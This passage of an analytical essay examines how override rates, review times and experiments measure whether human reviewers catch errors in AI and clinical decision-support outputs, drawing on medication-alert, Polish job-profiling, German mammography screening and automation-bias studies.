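In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for an agreed measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard alerts after seeing too many irrelevant ones. Only one review gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reported override rates, but just three reported whether overrides were appropriate, and two reported response times.

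Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. They acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing. It would at least distinguish a doctor who has stopped reading alerts from one who is dismissing bad ones efficiently. But somebody must judge which responses were appropriate, and experts disagree about this. In the Seoul study, the physician, pharmacist and nurse who assessed the doctors' responses reached only "fair" agreement before they discussed the cases, with a kappa of 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

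### Fast rejection and fast acceptance

Inattentive people tend to choose whichever response lets them get on with their work. A doctor who gets a medication alert can put the order through by overriding the alert, so inattentive doctors reject alerts quickly and have a high override rate. Someone working through a queue of AI outputs will usually find it easiest to approve each one, so inattentive reviewers accept outputs quickly and have a low override rate.

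Students in the experiment by Baysari and colleagues made more mistakes when the right response was inconvenient. Their odds of responding correctly were 4.5 times as high when they should have overridden the alert as when they should have cancelled the order. Cancelling left a drug on their task list unordered, and nobody told them when they had wrongly overridden an alert.

Override rates from medication alerts are therefore poor benchmarks for approval queues. A 90% override rate is not unusual for alerts, but in an approval queue it would mean either that the AI was nearly useless or that the reviewer was rejecting good work. Screen design can also make approval more attractive, whatever the quality of the output, for example by requiring a written reason for each rejection but only one click to approve.

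Review times and override rates are more useful when analyzed together. If a reviewer's fastest decisions are almost all approvals and the slower ones are mixed, the fast approvals are the obvious place to look for missed errors. This doesn't prove inattention, because correct outputs may be quicker to confirm. Rechecking a sample of the fast approvals would give an estimate of how many errors they contain.

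### The override-rate formula

The override rate depends on the AI as well as on the reviewer. If *q* is the AI's error rate, then:

override rate = *q* × catch rate + (1 − *q*) × false override rate

The first term covers wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the second covers rejected outputs that were right. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 summaries of case files and 2% of them contain a factual error. One reviewer compares each summary with the file, catches 90% of the errors and wrongly rejects 1% of the accurate summaries. Another reviewer never opens the files and rejects summaries only for clumsy wording, catching none of the factual errors and rejecting about 2.8% of the accurate summaries.

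| Reviewer | Wrong summaries rejected (of 200) | Good summaries rejected (of 9,800) | Override rate | Wrong summaries approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares with the file | 180 | 98 | 2.78% | 20 |
| Checks only the wording | 0 | 278 | 2.78% | 200 |

The two reviewers have the same override rate, but the second lets through ten times as many errors. The second might also log as much review time, if that includes time spent rewriting clumsy sentences.

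When errors are rare, the override rate depends mostly on how reviewers treat good outputs. With *q* at 2%, raising the false override rate by one percentage point adds 0.98 points to the override rate, while raising the catch rate by the same amount adds only 0.02. If the first reviewer became careless and caught 45% of errors instead of 90%, the override rate would fall only from 2.78% to 1.88%. A manager could easily overlook that change on a dashboard, even though the number of errors let through would have risen from 20 to 110.

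The formula has three unknowns, and a log gives only their combined result. An independent estimate of *q* helps most when the override rate is very low, because the catch rate cannot exceed the override rate divided by *q*. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who rejects 0.5% of outputs catches at most a quarter of the errors, even if every rejection is justified. Once the override rate is above *q*, this limit no longer restricts the catch rate. In the example, an override rate of 2.78% is compatible with any catch rate from 0% to 100%.

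Rechecking rejected summaries would quickly distinguish the two reviewers, since 65% of the first reviewer's rejections contain a real error and none of the second's do. Measuring how many errors they approved takes much more work. Only about one in 486 of the summaries the first reviewer approved is wrong, so a random sample of 100 would probably contain no errors. A random sample of 100 from the second reviewer's approvals would contain about two on average, and roughly one such sample in eight would contain none.

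The Seoul study provides a value for every term in the formula. Of the 382 alerts, 354 were irrelevant, so *q* was 92.7%. The doctors overrode 340 of these, a catch rate of 96%. They also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, a false override rate of 54%. These figures give the overall override rate of 92.9% that Park and colleagues reported. The doctors distinguished between good and bad alerts, so their review was a substantive check, but they still disregarded more than half of the relevant alerts.

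The researchers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, slightly below the 92.7% that a doctor would have scored by overriding every alert without reading it. The false override rate is more worrying, although it is based on only 28 alerts.

### Overrides in Polish job centres

Public officials often have to confirm a score or category that software has assigned. Poland introduced such a system in its job centres in 2014. It sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 pieces of information from their registration and an interview, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could accept the assigned profile or change it. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, early statistics indicated that clerks changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases.

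A wrong profile could have serious consequences. About 30% of people went into the third profile, meant for those with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal, even if a clerk had approved a mistake.

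The 1% rate alone can't show whether the clerks were diligent, because an accurate system would have left them little to correct. But this system was probably not that accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. These flaws don't establish an error rate, but they remove the main reason to assume it was tiny. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 1% of all profiles could have corrected at most a tenth of the errors.

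The low override rate also does not show that the clerks trusted the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres described profiling as useless in their daily work. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The rules also made it difficult to move a person to another category, according to an article from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. An override rate measures what reviewers do under their working conditions, and this may differ a good deal from what they believe about the output.

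The override rate may also leave out some cases where clerks disagreed with the computer. During the interview, clerks had to match each person's answers to fixed options, with 22 choices for the main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who expected an unsuitable profile could have picked a different option before the computer calculated the profile, and the log would then show an acceptance. AlgorithmWatch mentions that some decisions may have been adjusted to suit the unemployed person, but does not say how or how often.

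Interpreting the Polish figure would require an independent assessment of a random sample of profiles, including those that clerks accepted. It would also require the direction of the overrides, since moving someone out of the third profile gave them access to help and moving someone into it took that access away. Edits to the interview answers would show whether clerks were correcting the result earlier in the process. No such figures accompanied the 1% rate. The government moved to abolish the system by the end of 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled that its legal basis was inadequate.

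### Changes over time and differences between reviewers

A series of override rates from the same reviewers can show when something changed, which a single rate cannot, but the formula allows several explanations for the change. For example, the reviewer who checks summaries against the file has an override rate of 2.78%. If a software update halves the AI's error rate to 1%, the override rate will fall to about 1.9% with no change in the reviewer's behaviour. The same fall will occur if the AI stays the same and the reviewer becomes less strict, catching 60% of errors and wrongly rejecting 0.7% of good outputs. The software update halves the number of errors that get through, while the less strict reviewing quadruples it.

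The timing of a fall in override rates can help identify its cause. If every reviewer's rate drops in the week of an update, the AI or the mix of cases has probably changed. If rates drift down over months while the system and the cases stay the same, a change in the reviewers' behaviour is more likely. Falling review times would fit that explanation, but times also fall as people become familiar with a task, as the blood pressure alert at Duke showed.

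Differences by experience are similarly ambiguous. At two American training hospitals, first-year residents changed or removed the order after 11.6% of drug alerts, second-year residents after 10.5% and third-year residents after 8.9%. The decline could reflect growing fatigue or growing skill, if experienced residents make fewer mistakes and so receive a larger share of irrelevant alerts. The figures cover three months and compare different people in each year of training, so they do not show how any one resident changed.

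Comparing override rates across types of output can be more revealing. Ray and colleagues argue that similar override rates for every type of alert would suggest fatigue, because someone who reads the alerts should respond differently to useful and useless ones. Similarly, if the AI in an approval queue is known to make many more mistakes on handwritten forms than on typed ones, a reviewer who rejects 2% of each is probably not reading closely. A higher rejection rate for handwritten forms is weaker evidence of close reading, since a reviewer could reject more of them out of general suspicion without finding the actual errors.

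Comparisons between reviewers work best when the organisation assigns cases at random, so that everyone faces about the same error rate. Otherwise the reviewer with the hardest cases may reject more outputs because more of them are wrong. Override rates also vary by chance. Someone whose long-run rate is 2.78% will reject about 28 outputs in 1,000, but anything from 18 to 38 would be unsurprising. Two equally good reviewers could have rates of 2% and 3.5% in the same month.

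When reviewers' override rates differ by more than chance can explain, the reviewers are applying different standards, but the rates don't show whose standard is better. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where prescribers accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers reviewed eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates. They judged 68% of these overrides appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. Without the same review of prescribers who overrode less often, we can't tell whether the heavy overriders were less careful than their colleagues.

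## Times, overrides and cancers found in one German screening programme

The PRAIM study recorded review times, overrides and medical outcomes for the same cases, which studies of medication alerts rarely do. It covered 461,818 women screened for breast cancer at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and 119 radiologists read the scans. Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group (260,739) if at least one radiologist read her scan with AI support, and in the control group (201,079) if none did.

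In the German programme, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference of at least three radiologists decides whether to recall her.

### The normal tag and the safety net

The AI came with an image viewer made by Vara, a Berlin company, and combined a "normal" tag with a "safety net" alert. The tag marks the least suspicious scans in the radiologist's worklist, and Vara set the threshold so that about 60% of scans would be tagged. Radiologists still read these scans, but they know the AI's assessment from the start.

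The safety net covers the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. If the radiologist judges one of these scans clear without AI advice, an alert then highlights a region of the scan, and the radiologist either changes the assessment or keeps it. The remaining scans get neither a tag nor an alert.

An accepted alert therefore shows that the radiologist changed their mind. But when a radiologist clears a tagged scan, the record doesn't show whether they examined the scan and agreed with the tag or relied on the tag alone.

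### How long the radiologists took

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on scans with neither tag nor alert, and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. The mean was 39 seconds for tagged scans and 67 seconds for all untagged scans, including those in the safety net.

As with the medication alerts, a few long readings raise the mean above the median. If nine scans take 16 seconds each and one takes 246 seconds, the median is 16 seconds and the mean is 39 seconds, the same as for the tagged scans. A reading may be long because the scan was difficult or because a phone call interrupted it, and the published times don't show which.

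The tag may have made radiologists read faster, but the tagged scans were probably also easier. Reading times from the control group could have helped separate these explanations, but Eisemann and colleagues had no technical means of recording them. The software also scored the control group's scans and would have tagged 107,164 of them. If radiologists had cleared those scans in about 16 seconds without the tag, the tag would have made little difference to reading time. Vara's viewer also had a tab that presented the tagged scans one after another for faster reading, which may have saved time by itself.

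A 30-second minimum would flag most readings of tagged scans and about half the readings of scans with neither a tag nor an alert, whether or not the radiologist had missed anything. Testing whether fast readings were worse would require the reading time and the outcome for each scan. The public dataset from Eisemann and colleagues lists the readers, their responses to alerts and any cancer found, but not the reading times.

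### Responses to the safety net

In the AI group, 3,959 scans scored high enough to trigger the safety net. The alert appeared for only 2,233 of them, presumably because radiologists using the viewer had already judged the others suspicious. Radiologists accepted the alert on 1,077 scans, or 48%. Consensus conferences then recalled 541 of these women, and 204 of those recalled (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

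These 204 cases made up 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. They included 142 invasive cancers and 61 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. This early form made up 30% of the safety-net cancers and 20% of all cancers in the AI group, so some of the additional diagnoses may have led to unnecessary treatment.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably true of some. In one published example, neither radiologist noticed a 9-millimetre invasive tumour until the alert appeared. But on other scans, a second radiologist may have judged the scan suspicious without the alert. The public dataset counts an alert as accepted if any of up to three readers accepted it, even if a colleague had already found the scan suspicious. The 48% acceptance rate is therefore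 per scan, and individual radiologists may have accepted fewer than 48% of the alerts they saw, because an alert that one radiologist accepted and another rejected counts as accepted.

### Judging the rejected alerts

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and the study does not show how many of those rejections were mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to know which of these women had breast cancer found at or before their next screening, due two years later, and whether each tumour was in the region the alert had highlighted.

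A later cancer would not prove that the radiologist should have accepted the alert, because the tumour might not have been visible at the time. To check, radiologists would have to reread the original scans without knowing the outcomes. Byng, Strauch and colleagues, most of them Vara employees, studied interval cancers in the German programme and classed about one in six as visible on the earlier scan but missed. Follow-up would still undercount wrongly dismissed alerts, because slow-growing cancers that ultrasound and biopsy could have found might stay hidden for years.

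Cancer was found after 19% of the alerts that radiologists accepted. If 219 of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancer, the rate would be 19% in both groups, and the radiologists' choices would have been no better than accepting alerts at random.

The true number is probably much lower. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues ran a version of the same software on old Norwegian scans that radiologists had read without AI (*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, 2025). The 1% of scans with the highest scores included roughly 4,000 that no radiologist had flagged, and 96 of those were followed by an interval cancer within two years. At a similar rate, a little over 2%, about 25 interval cancers would have followed the 1,156 rejected alerts.

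If 25 of the rejections were mistaken, the radiologists would have rejected 56% of the wrong alerts and 11% of the right ones, which would make their review a substantive check. Cancers found at the next screening would narrow the gap between these two rates, but it would take nearly 200 of them to close it. The estimate is rough because the Norwegian radiologists never saw an alert and the two programmes may differ in other ways.

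### Overrides of the normal tag

The AI tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of them to a consensus conference anyway, an override rate of 5.2%. The conferences recalled 1,905 of the women, and 20 had cancer, about one for every 400 overrides. About one in 15 untagged scans sent to conference led to a cancer diagnosis. Nearly all the overrides of the normal tag were false alarms, as the override-rate formula predicts when errors are this rare.

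Some of these scans were not strictly overrides. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, so the doubts about a tagged scan may have come from a colleague who never saw the tag. In other cases the radiologists clearly overruled the tag. Eisemann and colleagues show a scan tagged normal on which both radiologists, using the viewer, found a mass that proved to be a 9-millimetre invasive cancer.

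The control group gives some idea of what radiologists do with similar scans when they read them without the AI viewer:

| Scans the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 scans | 13 | 23 |

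Radiologists in the AI group were about as willing to question these scans as those in the control group, but they found 20 cancers, when at the control group's rate they would have found 36. This could be automation bias, with the tag leading radiologists to overlook signs of cancer they would otherwise have noticed. It could also be chance, which would produce a gap at least this large roughly 6% of the time. Radiologists may also have moved the more worrying scans to their other software, which would put more cancers in the control group.

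### Reading hours per cancer

The mean reading time can be used to estimate how much work went into finding the 20 cancers. Suppose that two radiologists read every tagged scan and took 39 seconds each on average, and that this average also holds for radiologists who used other software. Reading the 154,891 scans would then take about 3,360 hours, or 168 hours per cancer, which is about a month of one radiologist's working time. The same calculation for untagged scans, at 67 seconds per reading, gives about 2.4 hours per cancer. Using the median of 16 seconds for tagged scans would give only 69 hours per cancer, because the median is little affected by the long readings.

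The estimate leaves out the conferences and the follow-up tests for the 1,885 recalled women who did not have cancer. If each conference took three radiologists two minutes, the 8,032 conferences would add about 800 hours, or 40 hours per cancer.

The safety net required much less work. No mean time is available for its scans, but even if each of the 2,233 alerts added five minutes, the total would be 186 hours, or about 55 minutes for each of the 204 cancers. The time per additional cancer would be higher if a second radiologist would have found some of them anyway.

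### Leaving tagged scans unread

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated a programme in which nobody reads the scans tagged normal. They counted all of these scans in the AI group as clear, which removed any recalls and cancer detections that had come from reading them. The number of readings fell by 56.7%. The cancer detection rate was still 16.7% higher than the control group's, and the recall rate was 15% lower. When radiologists read every scan, the detection rate was 17.6% higher than the control group's and the recall rate was 2.5% lower.

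The human check of tagged scans produced only 1.2% of the cancers found in the AI group, but 16% of the recalls. Whether to drop the check depends on how one weighs 20 earlier diagnoses against 1,885 false alarms and several thousand hours of work.

However, the simulation measures the value of a quick reading by radiologists who could often see the tag. If the tag caused them to miss cancers, the simulation underestimates the value of an independent reading. The simulation also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before. About one in 64 of those scans led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in 155 across the whole AI group, and readers might become more alert or more inclined to recall women when cancer is that common.

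A human check may also protect against a sudden fault in the AI, such as one introduced by a software update. Vara updated the AI models three times during the study. The simulation cannot measure that protection, because it uses results from a period when the AI worked well overall.

### The radiologists' choice of software

Radiologists in PRAIM, which was not a randomised trial, decided scan by scan whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the normal tag in the worklist before deciding. Some read all the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the images in the same program.

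As a result, the AI group contained more of the easy scans. In that group, 59.4% of scans had the normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that a difference in viewer use as small as 61.7% versus 66.8% could create a 13.6% gap in measured detection rates even if the AI had no effect. They had not expected this behaviour, so they changed their analysis plan to give more weight to scans that were comparable in which radiologists had read them and whether the AI had tagged them normal.

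Before the correction, the AI group's detection rate was 7.7% higher than the control group's, and after it, 17.6% higher. The AI group's recall rate went from 16% higher than the control group's to 2.5% lower. When the method was tested on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, the estimated difference was 0.8%, with a margin of error from −9.9% to 11.6%. This supports the correction but does not rule out a moderate remaining bias. Because the correction allows only for whether a scan had the normal tag, it could leave in bias from a tendency to move the most suspicious untagged scans to the other software.

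The reading times and the counts of overrides and alerts are uncorrected. The difference between 16 and 30 seconds comes only from scans that radiologists chose to read in Vara's viewer, so it may not reflect how they would read a full day's scans.

Vara funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper. Three authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were radiologists who took part in the study as Vara's customers.

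### Cancers that nobody found

PRAIM counted the cancers found at screening. If the AI tagged a scan normal and the radiologists cleared it, any cancer they missed would appear only later, as an interval cancer or at the next screening. The radiologists caught 20 wrong normal tags, but the total number of wrong tags is unknown, so the proportion they caught can't be calculated.

The Norwegian data suggest that the total could be much larger than 20. In the lowest-scoring half of scans, Hovda and colleagues counted 21 cancers found at screening and 342 interval cancers. In the lowest-scoring 70%, they counted 107 and 625, respectively. At those rates, 100 to 140 interval cancers would follow the 154,891 tagged scans in Germany. The radiologists' catch rate would then be around 15%, compared with a false override rate of about 5%. Many of the missed tumours would have been invisible at screening,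 so the catch rate for visible cancers should be higher.

Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate the rejected alerts after two to three years. All the women had passed the three-year mark by February 2026, but no results appear to have been published. The University of Lübeck, which ran the study with Vara, lists the project as finished in April 2025 and gives the original paper as its only publication. Vara announced no follow-up in its news posts up to June 2026.

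The Swedish MASAI trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The difference was small enough to be due to chance, and those rates compare whole screening programmes. To judge the German radiologists' decisions, researchers would need to link each later cancer to the tag or alert on the earlier scan. They could then use the logged reading times to check whether the mistaken decisions were also the fast ones.

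## Experiments that give reviewers wrong AI advice

The German study could not produce a catch rate because nobody knew how many of the AI's "normal" tags were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose correct answers they already know. They show people AI advice on each case, make sure some of it is wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong advice.

If there are only two possible answers, such as "fracture" and "no fracture", the results give both the catch rate and the false override rate.

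### Why an unaided reading matters

A low catch rate can mean that reviewers deferred to the AI, or that they could not have solved the cases anyway. Suppose radiologists read 80% of scans correctly when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong. If the wrong advice was given on difficult scans, and the same radiologists would have read only 55% of those correctly on their own, then the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the 30-point gap overstates automation bias.

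To isolate automation bias, researchers have to compare wrong advice with no advice on the same cases. Comparing wrong advice on some cases with right advice on others mixes the bias with differences in case difficulty.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. BI-RADS is a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps determine the next step in care. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, so there were no unaided readings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

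| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of studies of clinical AI, Sánchez (2026) says this experiment has strong internal validity, partly because it compares each radiologist with themselves. That removes differences between radiologists but not between mammograms. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder, which would explain some of the drop. Some of the drop also reflects the help that correct suggestions gave on the other mammograms, since the radiologists might not have reached 80% alone.

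But the difficulty of the scans is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%. The mistakes also leaned towards the AI's suggestions, which hard scans alone probably wouldn't cause. When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it more than the others, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions misled radiologists, but it doesn't show by how much.

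Comparing how often radiologists changed wrong and right suggestions also gives a rough test of whether their review was a substantive check. Inexperienced radiologists corrected 19.8% of the wrong suggestions and changed 20.3% of the right ones, which is no better than changing suggestions at random. They may have rejected somewhat more wrong suggestions than they corrected, because a radiologist could replace one wrong category with another. The very experienced group corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and changed 17.7% of the right ones, so their review was a substantive check.

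The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and presented them, with heatmaps, in software that imitated an AI product. This let them control which suggestions were wrong, but the errors may not resemble those of a real system. Sánchez points out that the error rate, 12 in 40, is also far higher than in clinical use. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. The apparent bias towards machines may partly be a general readiness to take advice.

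In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones three sets each of arm or hand X-rays, drawn at random from 21. Participants first decided without the AI whether an abnormality was present. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally its yes-or-no diagnosis with a percentage for its confidence. The AI was a real model that had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 sets.

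| Correct answers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| After all the advice | 62.6% | 57.5% |
| Change (percentage points) | +13.4 | −4.8 |

Right advice raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8, a total difference of 18.2. But accuracy after the advice differed by only about 5 points between the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong, because participants had found the latter easier to begin with. Without the first row, the AI's influence would therefore seem small. Differences in difficulty can hide the effect of advice as well as exaggerate it.

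Wrong advice lowered students' scores by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' scores by 4.3. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 32.7% of cases, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. Rainey and colleagues found a statistically significant change for cases the AI got right but not for those it got wrong.

The loss may have been small because participants had to answer before seeing the advice, so they could not skip examining the image themselves. People can also change an answer on a second look, without any advice. And participants had little accuracy to lose, since unaided they were right only 52.2% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. About 43% of them viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone.

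### Missed problems and false alarms

An AI system can mislead a reviewer by raising a false alarm or by failing to flag a real problem. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested both kinds of error with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. For each of nine fictional patients, the students prescribed drugs from a list that included one the patient should not receive.

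The software gave no alerts for three patients and a correct alert about the harmful drug for another three. For the remaining three, it gave no alert about the harmful drug and a false alert about a safe one. The researchers randomly varied which patients had which kind of alert, so differences in difficulty between patients should average out.

| Alerts | Students missed the harmful drug | Students left out the safe drug |
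|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Compared with no alerts, incorrect alerts raised students' omission errors by 28.7 percentage points and their commission errors by 56.9. The students could partly tell good alerts from bad ones, since they dismissed 36% of the false alerts and only 8% of the correct ones. By that measure their review was a substantive check, but they still did much worse than students who had no alerts.

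The missing alert and the false one always occurred together, which makes the omission errors harder to interpret. Students may have missed the harmful drug because they were waiting for an alert, or they may have stopped looking because they believed the false alert had identified the problem.

Lyell and colleagues told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them. Each alert and order screen gave access to a standard drug reference, and students were free to override any alert. They therefore had the authority and the data that European guidelines on human involvement call for, yet they accepted most of the wrong advice. But they were not experienced prescribers, and they missed nearly half the harmful drugs when working unaided.

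The experiment also tested whether complicated cases make automation bias worse. Three of the nine cases involved eight drugs to prescribe and 17 relevant pieces of information, compared with three drugs and six pieces of information in the others. Complexity made no difference to automation bias, but the complex cases were apparently not much harder, since students without alerts missed the harmful drug in 48.3% of complex cases and 45.8% of simple ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether difficulty affects automation bias. Interruptions during the task had no detectable effect.

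One possible remedy is for the system to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 American clinicians and 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The three common causes of such failure are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Each is treated differently, and a patient can have more than one.

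Every clinician treated three patients alone and then six with the AI's estimates of how likely each condition was. For three of those six, at least one estimate was generally wrong. One randomly chosen group saw all the estimates. In the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong ones. The table compares decisions about the conditions for which the AI's estimate was wrong or withheld:

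| | No AI | Wrong estimate shown | Estimate withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the estimates removed the extra unnecessary treatment, but clinicians left real conditions untreated as often as when they saw the wrong advice. Compared with using no AI, the increase in missed treatment was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may be the more dangerous mistake in these patients.

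The message meant that the AI might or might not suspect the condition, and clinicians in the second group had to confirm that they understood this. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, and the estimates still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. Whatever the reason, asking clinicians to decide alone halfway through an AI-assisted task did not restore the judgement they would have made without AI.

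The experiment tested an unusually favourable version of withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong estimate along with a few right ones. A system in real use would have to predict which of its estimates were wrong, perhaps from its own uncertainty, and would still show some wrong ones. Also, clinicians always treated the patients without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison.

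The 78 clinicians who had used decision support tools before seemed to do better. Their accuracy recovered fully when the AI withheld its estimates, and their rate of missed treatment was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians new to such tools. Experience with AI may have helped, but they were also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

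### Advice and drafts from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. One group received the original recommendations. The other group received versions in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

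Blinded assessors scored the physicians' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given unaltered advice and 73.3% in the group given some flawed advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Both groups received sound advice on half the cases, so the flawed advice probably lowered scores on the other half by more than 14 points.

Both groups diagnosed the same cases, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. But nobody worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. The prescribing experiment separates the two by including a condition with no alerts. Students missed the harmful drug 69.5 percentage points more often with incorrect alerts than with correct ones. Of that difference, 28.7 points were the increase in misses compared with having no alerts, and the other 40.8 were the reduction that correct alerts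 would have provided.

Sánchez points out that the trial also cannot show whether the course was useful, because every physician had taken it. Physicians without the training might have done even worse.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a rating and traffic-light colour based on the average judgement of three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

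The result suggests that catch rates depend on how a system presents its advice, not only on the reviewer's skill. However, some physicians may simply have followed the traffic light. If the three other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the colour would have encouraged physicians to accept it.

Reviewing a draft is a different task, because the person can send it without forming any judgement. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained planted mistakes. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the mistakes. Each mistake got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Even so, 90% agreed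 that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

According to Epocrates, a medical information service, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged. They edited the rest, but roughly a quarter of all the flawed drafts still contained the mistake after editing. Counting every edit as an override would give an override rate of 55% to 65% on the flawed drafts, nearly twice the catch rate.

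The published summary does not give the share of accurate drafts that doctors made worse, so it is unclear whether their review was a substantive check. The experiment also doesn't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves. Some of the flaws were harmful omissions, which a doctor writing quickly might also make.

Doctors outside the laboratory can ignore a draft altogether. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of AI drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so an unused draft often means only that nobody replied, not that anyone judged the draft to be bad.

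### Average gains and losses on wrong advice

Correct alerts cut the share of harmful drugs that students missed from 49.1% to 8.3%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. In that study, correct AI support made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice made decisions less accurate than they were without AI.

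The average effect of an AI system depends on how often it is wrong. If *q* is the share of cases with wrong advice, *G* the gain in accuracy from right advice and *L* the loss from wrong advice, then:

average change = (1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *L*

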